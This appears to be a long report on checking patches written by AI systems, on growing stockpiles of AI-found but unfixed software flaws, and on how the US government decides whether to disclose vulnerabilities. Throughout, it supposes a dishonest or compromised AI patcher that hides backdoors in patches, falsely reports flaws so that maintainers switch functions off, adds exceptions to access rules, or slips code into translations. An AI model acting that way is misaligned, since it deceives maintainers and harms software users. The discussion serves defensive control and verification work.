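The easiest limits to enforce are on how much a patch changes and where. Xu and colleagues give an example prompt that tells a patching model to fix only the vulnerability and change as few lines as possible. A misaligned or compromised model could ignore that instruction, but a short program can enforce a similar rule by rejecting any patch that changes a function outside an approved list. The list should normally exclude test files and build scripts, since the XZ Utils attacker used such files to hide and install a backdoor.

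A limit on a patch's size does not show what the permitted lines do, and the 2003 attack on Linux needed only two lines. A tight limit would also exclude many legitimate patches. *Talos* (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017) examined fixes for 131 vulnerabilities in five open-source programs and found that a patch averaged 54 lines in four functions.

A template is stricter because it also fixes the form of the change. One for buffer overflows might be:

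```c
if (LENGTH > CAPACITY) return ERROR;
```

The AI system chooses where to put the line and what replaces the three words in capitals. A simple program then checks that nothing else has changed and that the condition only reads values. This check would have excluded the Linux backdoor, which set a value inside a condition.

The system could still choose the wrong place or the wrong limit, and returning early might skip code that releases memory. But a reviewer has four choices to check instead of 54 lines, and can compare the limit with the size of the buffer.

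### Switching off the faulty function

Users can sometimes avoid a flaw by using a setting that turns off the feature containing it. Huang and colleagues found such a workaround for only about a quarter of the vulnerabilities they studied, and some workarounds turned off far more than the flawed feature. For example, a flaw in the web server lighttpd affected one login method, but the only setting that avoided it disabled all login methods.

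Huang and colleagues built Talos to create more precise workarounds automatically. Most programs already contain code for handling errors, such as a corrupted file or a lost connection. Talos finds this code and makes the program run it instead of the vulnerable function. In the OpenSSL example, `read_message` would return its usual error for every message, whether or not it contained a long vector.

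The developer needs to know only which function contains the flaw, and a crash report usually shows that. A full patch requires understanding exactly what goes wrong, which can take much longer. Developers needed five attempts over 96 days to patch one flaw in the file server ProFTPD.

Talos blocked the exploits for all 11 real vulnerabilities the researchers tried it on. From tests of 320 workarounds, they estimated that Talos could neutralise 75.1% of potential vulnerabilities. In 71.3% of those cases, users would lose about as little as they do with an ordinary configuration change. Talos therefore offers a tolerable workaround for about 54% of potential vulnerabilities, roughly twice as many as existing settings do.

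Such a workaround is not quite a restricted patch, because harmless messages also get an error. But nobody has to work out which messages are harmful, so a dishonest system can't misstate which ones are. The maintainer still has to trust Talos to find suitable error-handling code using rules of thumb. Huang and colleagues accept a small risk that a workaround will make the program shut down, as long as attackers can't read or change its data.

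An AI system could abuse this method by falsely reporting flaws in important functions so that maintainers switch those functions off. Requiring a working proof of vulnerability with each report largely prevents this.

Workarounds can also protect software that will never get a proper patch. *Rapid Vulnerability Mitigation with Security Workarounds* (Huang and Tan, 2019) extended the idea to compiled programs, so the user doesn't need the source code.

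### Deriving the patch from a rule

Senx, a tool that some of the same researchers presented in 2019, writes a more selective patch. It takes human-written safety rules, such as "never write past the end of a buffer", and one input that triggers the flaw. It finds which rule the program broke and where, then uses the program's own variables to write a check that enforces the rule.

For the OpenSSL flaw, such a check would compare the vector's length with the buffer's size, so it would stop every oversized vector, not just the 400-byte one in the proof. Senx handled three kinds of flaw, including buffer overflows, and fixed about three quarters of the 42 real vulnerabilities in its evaluation.

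No language model writes any of the code, so the maintainer has to trust only the rules and Senx itself. An AI system could still supply the input that triggers the flaw. If that input didn't trigger a flaw, the program wouldn't break any rule and Senx would have nothing to patch.

### Comparing the old program with the new one

A patch that doesn't follow a template needs a different kind of check. The simplest is differential testing, which runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and looks for different results. If the patch fixes a memory flaw, a sanitizer can first filter out the inputs that trigger the flaw, since the old program's behaviour on those inputs doesn't show what the new program should do.

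If a million inputs show no difference, the maintainer can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million inputs of that kind would show one. This is good evidence against accidental changes in ordinary use but weak evidence against a backdoor, because an attacker won't choose inputs at random.

Bounded model checking covers every input up to a chosen limit. The checker turns the program into logical conditions, with each loop repeated at most, say, 20 times, and a solver looks for any input that breaks a stated property. If a message can contain a list of fields, this check covers all possible contents of the first 20 but would miss a backdoor that needs a 21st. The maintainer also has to trust the checker's description of everything outside the code, such as the operating system.

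An equivalence proof removes the limit by covering every input. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, but a patched program is an unusually easy case because most of it hasn't changed. A small patch is therefore easier to prove harmless, as well as easier to read. In the OpenSSL example, the checker only has to establish that both versions call the same `decrypt` function with the same data, and can ignore how `decrypt` works.

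If a legitimate patch reorganises several functions, the checker may be unable to prove that the patch preserves the program's behaviour, even when it does. The maintainer then has to simplify the patch or review it by hand.

### A proof that comes with the patch

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a mathematical proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. The recipient runs a small checker, which accepts the program only if the proof is valid and matches the code.

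An AI system could likewise supply a proof with each patch. Submitting false proofs repeatedly wouldn't help a dishonest system, because a sound checker rejects every one, whereas a tired human reviewer might eventually accept a bad patch.

Necula's method can also apply to compiled machine code, so the user no longer has to trust the compiler. This would have helped against Ken Thompson's altered compiler. The user still has to trust the checker and the rules.

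Necula's early examples were mostly about memory safety, and a proof of memory safety wouldn't rule out the OpenSSL backdoor above. Ruling it out requires a proof that the patched program handles every harmless input as the original did.

A patch can be required to leave the program's behavior unchanged except on harmful inputs. This requirement is easier to state than everything the program should do, because the old program serves as the description. A maintainer could use almost the same statement for every patch, changing only the part about harmful inputs. The maintainer should write that part, or take it from a rule, before the AI system starts work.

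### What language models have proved so far

ESBMC-AI, a research tool first described in 2023, connects a language model to a bounded model checker. The checker finds an input that breaks a safety rule and passes the details to the model. The model rewrites the code, and the checker examines the new version. If the new version passes, it satisfies the safety rules within the checker's bounds. The check doesn't show that harmless inputs still produce the same results, so a backdoor could remain.

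The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge relied on weaker evidence. None of the checks that Zhang and colleagues list for the seven finalists proves that a patch preserves the program's behavior on harmless inputs.

Xu and colleagues describe two newer systems, Google DeepMind's CodeMender and OpenAI's Aardvark, as combining language models with methods that include formal verification. They note that both are proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how they work.

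### Google's CodeMender

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), Google's public account of its patching agent, describes an agent that uses Gemini Deep Think models, a debugger and tools for searching code. The agent can check its patches with static analysis, differential testing, fuzzing and SMT solvers. A separate model compares the old and new code and looks for unwanted changes.

In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects of up to 4.5 million lines of code. Researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches the researchers or the maintainers rejected, so the 72 fixes show that CodeMender can produce useful patches but not how often it does. They also don't mention a proof for any of the fixes.

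Some of these patches would be hard to fit into a template. In one case, the crash report showed a buffer overflow, but the cause was in how the program tracked nested XML elements. In another, the agent had to change a custom system that generates C code.

CodeMender also does a more restricted kind of work. Google used it to add bounds annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library. An annotation states how much memory a pointer may reach, as in this simplified example:

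```c
void copy_row(uint8_t *__counted_by(length) row, size_t length);
```

The annotation means that "row" points to "length" bytes. The `-fbounds-safety` option makes the compiler add checks that stop the program if it tries to access memory beyond those bytes. In 2023 attackers used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made this flaw, and most other overflows in the annotated code, impossible to exploit "forever".

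Even with the annotations in place, an attacker could crash the program, and the protection lasts only while developers keep the annotations correct and the compiler option on. But annotations are very well suited to an untrusted patch, because if a maintainer deletes them from the new version and gets exactly the old one, the patch can't contain any hidden code.

CodeMender's work on libwebp didn't always stay within that form. In one of Google's examples, the agent also changed a function, and a language model judged whether the function still did the same thing. Google calls this a check of "functional equivalence", but it doesn't prove equivalence. The model could miss a subtle change, especially if someone had compromised it. Human review was therefore still the main safeguard against a malicious change.

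### How many flaws fit a template?

The 63 flaws planted in the AI Cyber Challenge allow a rough estimate. The table groups them by the organisers' labels and Zhang and colleagues' descriptions. The last column is a judgement about the simplest plausible patch.

| Kind of flaw | Number | Simplest plausible patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing outside a buffer | 27 | Add a bounds check |
| Using a pointer that leads nowhere | 4 | Check the pointer first |
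| Letting an outsider control a text format | 2 | Use a fixed format |
| Unsafe settings for reading XML | 2 | Change the settings |
| Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 4 | Check the location, using the project's own rules |
| Requesting too much memory, or a number growing too large | 4 | Add a limit, which someone has to choose |
| Running far too long | 8 | Usually correct the loop or the algorithm |
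| Using memory after releasing it, or releasing it twice | 4 | Usually change which code releases it |
| Other flaws, such as command injection | 8 | Varies |

The 35 flaws in the first four rows (56%) fit standard templates fairly well. Adding the next two rows brings the total to 43 (68%), but somebody would have to supply a rule or a limit for each project.

Even 56% is probably a little high. In libexif, which reads information stored in photographs, one flaw labelled as an overflow came from a pointer to memory the program no longer owned, so adding a check where the program crashed didn't fix the cause. Two of the 35 flaws were simple planted backdoors, which a maintainer would want to delete rather than guard with a check.

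Results from basic patching agents support an estimate of about half. Claude Code and MultiRetrieval correctly patched 36 of the 63 flaws between them. Zhang and colleagues say most of these had well-known fixes, such as bounds checks, null checks (which test for a pointer that leads nowhere) and safer XML settings.

Templates also help when a project repeats the same mistake. Three competition systems recognised the pattern behind the five overflows in shadowsocks and patched some of them without a proof. If such fixes followed a template, a maintainer could safely accept them, since an unnecessary bounds check does little harm if the limit is right.

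The results would differ for other software. The organisers chose flaws in C and Java that a computer could confirm automatically, and many were memory flaws. A website written in a modern language would have few memory flaws and many more mistakes in controlling who can see which data.

### Flaws that need a redesign

The competition's systems and the two basic agents all failed to patch seven of the Java flaws. Four of these were infinite loops. An obvious patch template would stop a loop after a fixed number of iterations, and many agents tried something like this. Expert reviewers counted it as an error because it left the cause of the loop in place.

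A fixed limit on a loop can also break the program for honest users. If the limit is 10,000 rounds and a long but valid document needs 12,000, the program will fail to open it. There is no general method for telling a very slow loop from an endless one, so the maintainer has to know what the program is for.

Sometimes valid inputs trigger a flaw. For example, the Ruby interpreter mruby mishandled some valid calls with 15 arguments. A restricted patch would make the interpreter reject those calls. That is safer than reading the wrong memory, but it isn't a proper fix, because the calls should work.

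Patches for mistakes about access are harder still to verify. Suppose a hospital's software lets any doctor open any patient's record. No sanitizer will report this, because the program isn't doing anything technically wrong. The hospital has to decide which doctors may see which records before anyone can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An AI system that writes both the rule and the patch could add an exception to the rule, and the patch would still pass verification.

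Fixing an error in a protocol, the agreed way for two programs to communicate, may require changing harmless messages too. In 2009 researchers found such an error in TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. The error let an attacker insert text at the start of someone else's connection when the two sides renegotiated their encryption settings. OpenSSL's developers released a version that switched off renegotiation, and a few months later released one that supported a corrected protocol, which both sides of a connection had to adopt.

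That sequence is a good model for patches from an AI system. A restricted patch or workaround can go out quickly, because the maintainer can verify it without trusting its author. People can then design the full fix and review it more carefully. Huang and colleagues intended their workarounds to be used this way. However, even a temporary patch helps attackers find the flaw.

### Rewriting the program in a safer language

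A project could also do the opposite and rewrite the whole program in a memory-safe language such as Rust or Java, where the compiler and run-time checks prevent most memory errors. Code that tries to write past the end of a buffer either doesn't compile or stops with an error. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, announced in 2024, aims to automate translation of C programs into Rust.

Rewriting the competition's C programs in Rust would probably have prevented most of their 40 planted flaws, or at least made the programs stop safely when the flaws were triggered. But the organisers also planted 23 flaws in programs written in Java, which is already memory-safe. These flaws included command injection, infinite loops and access to forbidden files, which memory safety doesn't prevent.

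Translating the program into Rust wouldn't prevent the OpenSSL backdoor either. A line that accepts any message containing a secret number is legal in Rust, and a dishonest translator could put it anywhere. Translating Wireshark would mean replacing 4.9 million lines, as many as in about 90,000 patches of average length. The old program could still serve as a specification for the new one, but a checker would have no unchanged code to skip.

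Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its memory protections in sections marked "unsafe". A reviewer can find these with a simple search, so a project could require the AI system to avoid them or justify each one. That would limit memory errors, but it would not show that the translated code does the same thing as the original.

Translation is therefore easiest to justify for small pieces of code that read untrusted data and have a long history of memory flaws. OpenSSL's message reader is a plausible candidate. A project could translate such code first and compare the translation closely with the original, while using bounds annotations and restricted patches for the millions of lines that nobody has time to rewrite.

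## Known but unfixed vulnerabilities as a stockpile

A maintainer can verify a patch and release it, but the flaw remains on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the update. Until they do, anyone who knows about the flaw may know a way into those machines. All such flaws together make up a stockpile:

```
stockpile = vulnerabilities found − vulnerabilities fixed on users' machines
```

A "stockpile" of vulnerabilities usually means flaws that spy agencies keep secret in order to exploit them. But a purely defensive programme builds a stockpile too, because fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it. The unchecked copy in OpenSSL was known but unfixed for at least 44 days, although everyone involved was trying to get rid of it.

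Searching software for flaws produces a list of them in one place, often with a proof that each can be exploited, even though the search adds no flaws and an attacker could have found them anyway.

### Anthropic's public count

The best public view of such a stockpile is Anthropic's dashboard, which covers flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software. The table compares the first results, from May, with those that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

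| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled.

Other flaws haven't reached a maintainer. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through this checking process. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic may have reported some directly. But it says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity. In May, Anthropic put the number of confirmed but unreported flaws of high or critical severity at 827.

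The count of 629 patches is probably too low, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to search for the patch with Claude. Many reports are also recent, so maintainers may still be working on the patches. But 629 is too high as a count of flaws that have left the stockpile, because Anthropic counts a patch when the maintainer produces it, whether or not users install it.

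The dashboard also leaves out everything found by other companies' systems and the flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own software, which included more than ten thousand of high or critical severity by May. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* estimated that more than 3,200 AI-discovered flaws were still under embargo, meaning that those who knew about them had agreed to keep them private, while only 60 to 65 were public. Sonatype sells software security products and based its estimate on vendors' claims, so the figure is only a rough guide.

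The totals can also go down. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the number of reported flaws fell between October and November, mostly because the company discovered that many of its findings duplicated one another.

Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match it. This makes it hard for Anthropic to change a finding after publishing its hash, but it doesn't reveal findings that Anthropic never published a hash for.

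### How large the stockpile gets

A result from the mathematics of queues, known as Little's law, gives the size of a stockpile when flaws leave it as fast as they arrive:

```
size of stockpile = flaws found per day × average days until fixed for users
```

Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme finds 20 flaws a day. Each flaw takes 10 days to confirm, 20 to report and 30 to patch, and the patch takes another 60 to reach users' machines, a total of 120 days. The stockpile then contains 20 × 120 = 2,400 flaws, half of which already have a patch. If the programme finds flaws twice as fast, the stockpile doubles, even though each flaw gets fixed as quickly as before. Halving the installation time would remove 600 flaws, as many as writing every patch instantly would.

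A recent flaw in PHP, the language that WordPress and many other website systems run on, was fixed 63 days after it was found. The security firm Wiz used AI to find the flaw, which let a stranger run code on a site without logging in. According to a timeline that Willison reproduces, Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August 2026 and reported its findings five days later. PHP's developers acknowledged the reports after another 28 days and released a fix 30 days after that. Websites then still had to install the update.

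If flaws arrive faster than people can fix them, the stockpile keeps growing. Suppose 20 arrive each day and maintainers can fix 12. The backlog grows by eight a day and reaches 2,920 after a year. If maintainers work through it in order, a flaw that arrives then will wait about 243 days before anyone starts on it, and later ones will wait longer.

Maintainers can limit the damage by fixing the most serious flaws first. If only five of the 20 flaws arriving each day are serious, they can keep up with those and let the others wait. This works only if the severity ratings are right, since a dangerous flaw that the model rated minor could wait for years.

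Anthropic's figures suggest that flaws are being reported faster than they are patched. In the 164 days between the two counts, its total of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and its total of known patches by about three. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks. If every reported flaw took that long, about 300 would be waiting for a patch at this rate, not 4,458. The average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, which leaves out the slowest cases, and minor flaws may take longer.

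The delay before reporting is also growing. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic had reported 6.9% of its candidates in roughly 60 days and would need about 2.4 years to report them all at that pace. By November, the number of unreported candidates had risen from about 21,400 to 32,900. Some of these are false alarms or duplicates that nobody needs to report.

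The growth should eventually slow, because old code contains a limited number of flaws and developers can search new code before releasing it. Anthropic's totals show no sign of a slowdown so far. Claude produced almost 15,000 more candidates in those 164 days, although Anthropic may have been searching more software.

### What would a thief gain?

Working exploits are expensive. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons in working order would cost a military programme between $125 million and $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. A weapon needs much more than a flaw, and most flaws in a defensive stockpile would be of little use by themselves, but a thief could pick the most useful from thousands.

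A theft of this kind has already caused enormous damage. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and criminals used one of them in the WannaCry worm, which spread around the world in May 2017. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that the tool exploited two months earlier, but many users hadn't installed it.

Someone who steals a list of unfixed flaws gains only the ones they didn't already know about. If other people often find the same flaws independently, which is called rediscovery, keeping the list secret protects users less than it seems to, and fixing the flaws quickly matters more. If rediscovery is rare, secrecy protects users better, but a stolen list is worth more because almost all the flaws on it are new to the thief.

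### Two studies of rediscovery

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often rediscovery happens, and their results were far apart.

RAND obtained data covering 2002 to 2016 on 207 exploits and the vulnerabilities they used. The data came from a private research group that RAND called BUSBY and treated as a stand-in for a government. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* describes how the researchers divided the period into equal intervals, counted how many of the group's secret flaws someone else had found and made public by the end of each interval, and took the median.

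*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study, estimated how much of a stockpile of secret software flaws other people would find and disclose. The estimate was 5.7% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Severe flaws didn't get fixed any sooner than minor ones, according to The Intercept (2017).

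In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead used public data on 2,679 vulnerabilities in four open-source products, almost all of high or critical severity. They found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the vulnerabilities. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. Where they could follow rediscovery over time, most of it happened soon after the first report.

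| Flaws studied | Rediscovered within about 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's secret flaws | 0.87% | 5.7% |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Critics thought RAND's figure was too low. Flashpoint objected that nobody could check it because the data were private. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said that exploits typically lasted closer to one year than seven (Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

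Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised a more basic problem with RAND's study, which measured how often secret flaws became public. If a foreign spy agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and also kept it secret, the study would have counted that flaw as undiscovered. Ablon acknowledges that comparing several private collections would have been better.

Herr and Schneier admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) that many apparent duplicates in their Chrome data came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The figures above come from the corrected version of their study. They also withdrew a claim that rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, since nobody outside the agency knows which flaws it holds.

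Even the corrected rates may be too low, because researchers have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is public, and criminals don't report flaws. The records are also incomplete. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one. But some apparent rediscoveries weren't fully independent, because researchers watch one another's work and look in the same places.

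The two studies can both be roughly right, because they looked at different kinds of flaw. BUSBY collected flaws it could exploit, and such a group has good reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. The public databases include many that are easier to find. Data from the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, which Herr and colleagues cite, fit this explanation. In those data, 16.9% of the most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with over 25% of those in the next two severity grades.

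As a rough illustration, suppose the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic has reported and that have no known patch all stayed unfixed for a year. At the rates in the table, someone else would find between about 250 and 980 of them. Even at the highest rate, more than three quarters of the list would still be new to most people who stole it. So there is a strong case for both fixing the flaws quickly and guarding the list.

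### Do AI systems find the same flaws?

Both studies are older than today's AI systems. If thousands of people run the same few models over the same popular software, rediscovery ought to become more common.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) argues that maintainers should treat any flaw a language model finds as already public. He points to a case in which several groups using language models reported the same flaw while the first report was still private. Tarreau (2026), a Linux developer, replied that he was increasingly treating such flaws this way.

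Garrity reports another case, in which Aisle found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. In several entries in Anthropic's ledger, the patch also seems to predate the report, which suggests that the maintainer or another researcher found the flaw first.

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether three AI models could rediscover six flaws linked to another model, Anthropic's Mythos. The flaws were in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and the video software FFmpeg. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. The researchers gave the models the right file to search, which removed much of the difficulty, but didn't tell them what was wrong with it.

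Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Opus in one and Moonshot's Kimi K2 in none. The models often reported other suspicious-looking code in the file. GPT-5.5 always found the FreeBSD flaw, a copy into a 128-byte buffer without a length check, much like the flaw in OpenSSL. No model found the flaws in OpenBSD or Linux, where finding them required tracking how several parts of the code affect one another.

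The low total doesn't show that rediscovery is rare. Each attempt had a small budget, with at most 15 minutes per stage, and a determined searcher could run hundreds of attempts. The models were also weaker than today's best, and one may have been older than reported. David and Gervais call it Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.

The results are easier to reconcile with the maintainers' experience if some flaws are rediscovered more often than others. Simple flaws are probably found repeatedly, and subtle ones much less often. Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for AI-discovered flaws that is comparable to the 2017 figures, so the size of each group is unclear.

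Attackers are also looking for vulnerabilities. In May 2026, Google reported what it thought might be the first known case of criminals using AI to find a zero-day and build an exploit for it, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*. The flaw would have let them bypass two-factor authentication, a second login check, but their attempt to use it failed. Google inferred from features of their code, such as excessive comments and a made-up severity rating, that they had used AI. This is good circumstantial evidence but not proof.

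### Deleting the list isn't enough

Knowledge of a flaw that an AI system has found can survive in at least three places.

The database holds the reports and proofs, so it is the most convenient place to steal them from. The security firms that check the findings also have copies, and there are more in maintainers' private trackers. Rules on who may hold these records can reduce the number of copies, but the people fixing a flaw need to know what it is.

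**The agents' logs and memory.** An agent that finds a flaw usually leaves a record of the code it read, the ideas it tried and the input that finally worked. David and Gervais stored the raw response to every model call in their experiment. Keeping such records is good research practice, and investigators need them to find out whether a model withheld something. But a thief who can't get into the database of unfixed flaws might reconstruct much of it from the logs. Agents can also leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's agents did in the storage of the company's package server, and someone who clears the official records may not know that those notes exist.

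**The model.** A model that found a flaw once can often find it again, even if its operator has deleted the database and every log. Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in 10% of its attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that it finds the flaw at least once in 22 attempts is:

```
1 − 0.9^22 = 90%
```

GPT-5.5's attempts cost David and Gervais about $3.40 each, so 22 attempts would cost about $75. This assumes the thief knows which file to search, though a leak of the file name alone would be enough for that. Without the file name, the thief would have to search far more code and sort real flaws from false alarms. A stolen list is therefore worth much more than access to the model, at least for flaws that are hard to find.

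The operator can delete the first two kinds of record but can do very little about the third. Withdrawing the model would help only until another developer released one as good.

### Clues that lead to an exploit

Fixing a flaw can also reveal it to attackers. They have long compared old and new versions of a program to learn what a patch fixes, but with AI they may now need only a hint about the flaw to find it.

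Willison (2026) describes the experience of Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Within about ten minutes of a patch being shared for discussion, a website was receiving requests that tried to reach files outside its permitted folder. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public code. That is plausible, but scanners constantly try this kind of attack on websites, so the timing could have been a coincidence.

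Madhavapeddy's other observation is harder to dismiss. He says his own agents found the exploit when he told them only roughly what the flaw was about (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). He could have used it well before the patch was public. An agent given a rough description doesn't have to choose among thousands of possible flaws, just as the models in David and Gervais's test didn't have to choose a file.

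Something similar happened with the PHP flaws. According to an account Willison quotes, a video helped people develop exploits faster, and the exploits spread more widely on 21 October, the day the patch came out. Website owners had no time to install the patch first.

A fix can also be public without being available to most users. Developers usually make changes in a project's main code, then copy the important ones into the versions that people install. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes projects that fixed a vulnerability in the main code but forgot to copy the fix into the latest release. The description of the change often names the security advisory, so an attacker can find the fix with a search.

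Nisimi says he has found thousands of these gaps with an automated search. He doesn't break them down by severity, and his employer sells security products, but anyone can check a particular case by comparing the two versions. Small projects are especially likely to have gaps because their few, busy maintainers have to copy fixes by hand.

These gaps make the patch count on Anthropic's dashboard harder to interpret. The main page defines "patched upstream" as a flaw for which maintainers have created and released a fix. The glossary requires only that a patch has "landed", which could include a fix that is in the main code but not yet in a release. If some of the 629 patches are unreleased, attackers can already read them but users can't yet install them.

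Many flaws remain in the stockpile long after a fix is available. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a finding by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that attackers have most success with a vulnerability in the first two years after it becomes public. Orca Security, a vendor, reported in 2026 that 46% of organisations were still exposed to Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java library that became public in December 2021. That figure may not represent organisations in general. But guarding a list of secret flaws does not protect an organisation that still runs software with a flaw that has been public for years.

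## Who should hold the findings and decide when to disclose them

Whoever keeps the list of unfixed flaws largely decides who hears about each flaw first. Governments have faced this problem for longer than AI developers. A spy agency that finds a flaw in Windows can protect its own country by reporting it to Microsoft, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers.

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in the outcome.

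### How the equities process works

The government set up the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. According to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, officials revealed it while denying a Bloomberg report that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years. Michael Daniel, who had advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held, and not in the way the rules required.

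The current charter dates from November 2017. Dark Reading (2017) presents it as a response to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's hacking tools. A board makes the decisions. Its members come from the intelligence agencies, including the NSA and CIA, and from departments such as Defense, Homeland Security, State, Treasury and Commerce. Nobody from outside the government has a vote. The National Security Council oversees the board, and the NSA runs its secretariat.

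The board weighs four kinds of interest. The first is defence, which covers how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The second is the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, including whether another method would work as well. The third and fourth are the government's relations with companies and with other countries. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

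The steps, as Zetter describes them, are:

1. The agency that found the flaw sends the secretariat a description and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
4. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to disclose it. If not, the board reconsiders the flaw every year.

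If officials learn that criminals or another country are already using the flaw, the board has one business day to reconsider. It can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling only certain organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

A flaw can skip the review if an agency bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or a foreign government shared it under a similar arrangement. Zetter explains that a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exception therefore covers flaws that other people are especially likely to have.

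### What the process has produced

The NSA has said it disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Lincoln Daily News reported that a former White House official thought it reasonable to assume the agency had used many of these for spying before disclosing them.

The first official count of disclosed vulnerabilities came out only in early 2025. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports that the US government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The appendix doesn't give the number kept secret, and the intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 were patched.

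Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated from interviews, public documents and budgets that the NSA held only dozens of flaws, according to Fortune (2016). The later figures allow a rough check. Suppose the 29 new disclosures were 91% of all new submissions, and each flaw the board kept lasted 6.9 years, as in RAND's study:

```
29 ÷ 0.91 − 29 ≈ 3 flaws kept per year
3 per year × 6.9 years ≈ 20 flaws held at a time
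```

This is close to Healey's estimate, but it leaves out every flaw that never went through the review. It is also hard to see how a board that keeps about three flaws a year came to release ten old ones in 2023. Either that year was unusual or the board had been keeping more than the 91% figure suggests.

Only the duty to report to Congress is set by law. A president can change the rest, and Healey told Zetter he could easily imagine the default switching from disclosure to secrecy.

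### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The WannaCry worm used EternalBlue, a stolen NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The tool let an attacker take over a machine without anyone clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. After the agency learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

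On 12 May, WannaCry began spreading between unpatched computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya, another destructive program, used the same tool in June, and the White House later put its damage at about $10 billion.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military, and wanted governments to report flaws to vendors instead of storing them. The Washington Times (2017) linked the new charter to growing concern about hoarded exploits. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*, a 2024 law article, cites the two attacks as examples of the risks of governments using hacking tools, especially ones they have bought.

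The process also had defenders. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, written after the Shadow Brokers' first leak and before WannaCry, called it a good process for a critical job, though it urged the White House and NSA to act openly to keep the public's trust. Slow updates were also partly to blame for WannaCry, since Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when the attack began.

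But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, most of those machines would probably have had the patch long before anyone could steal the tool. The five years of spying may have been valuable, but the public can't judge whether they were worth the damage.

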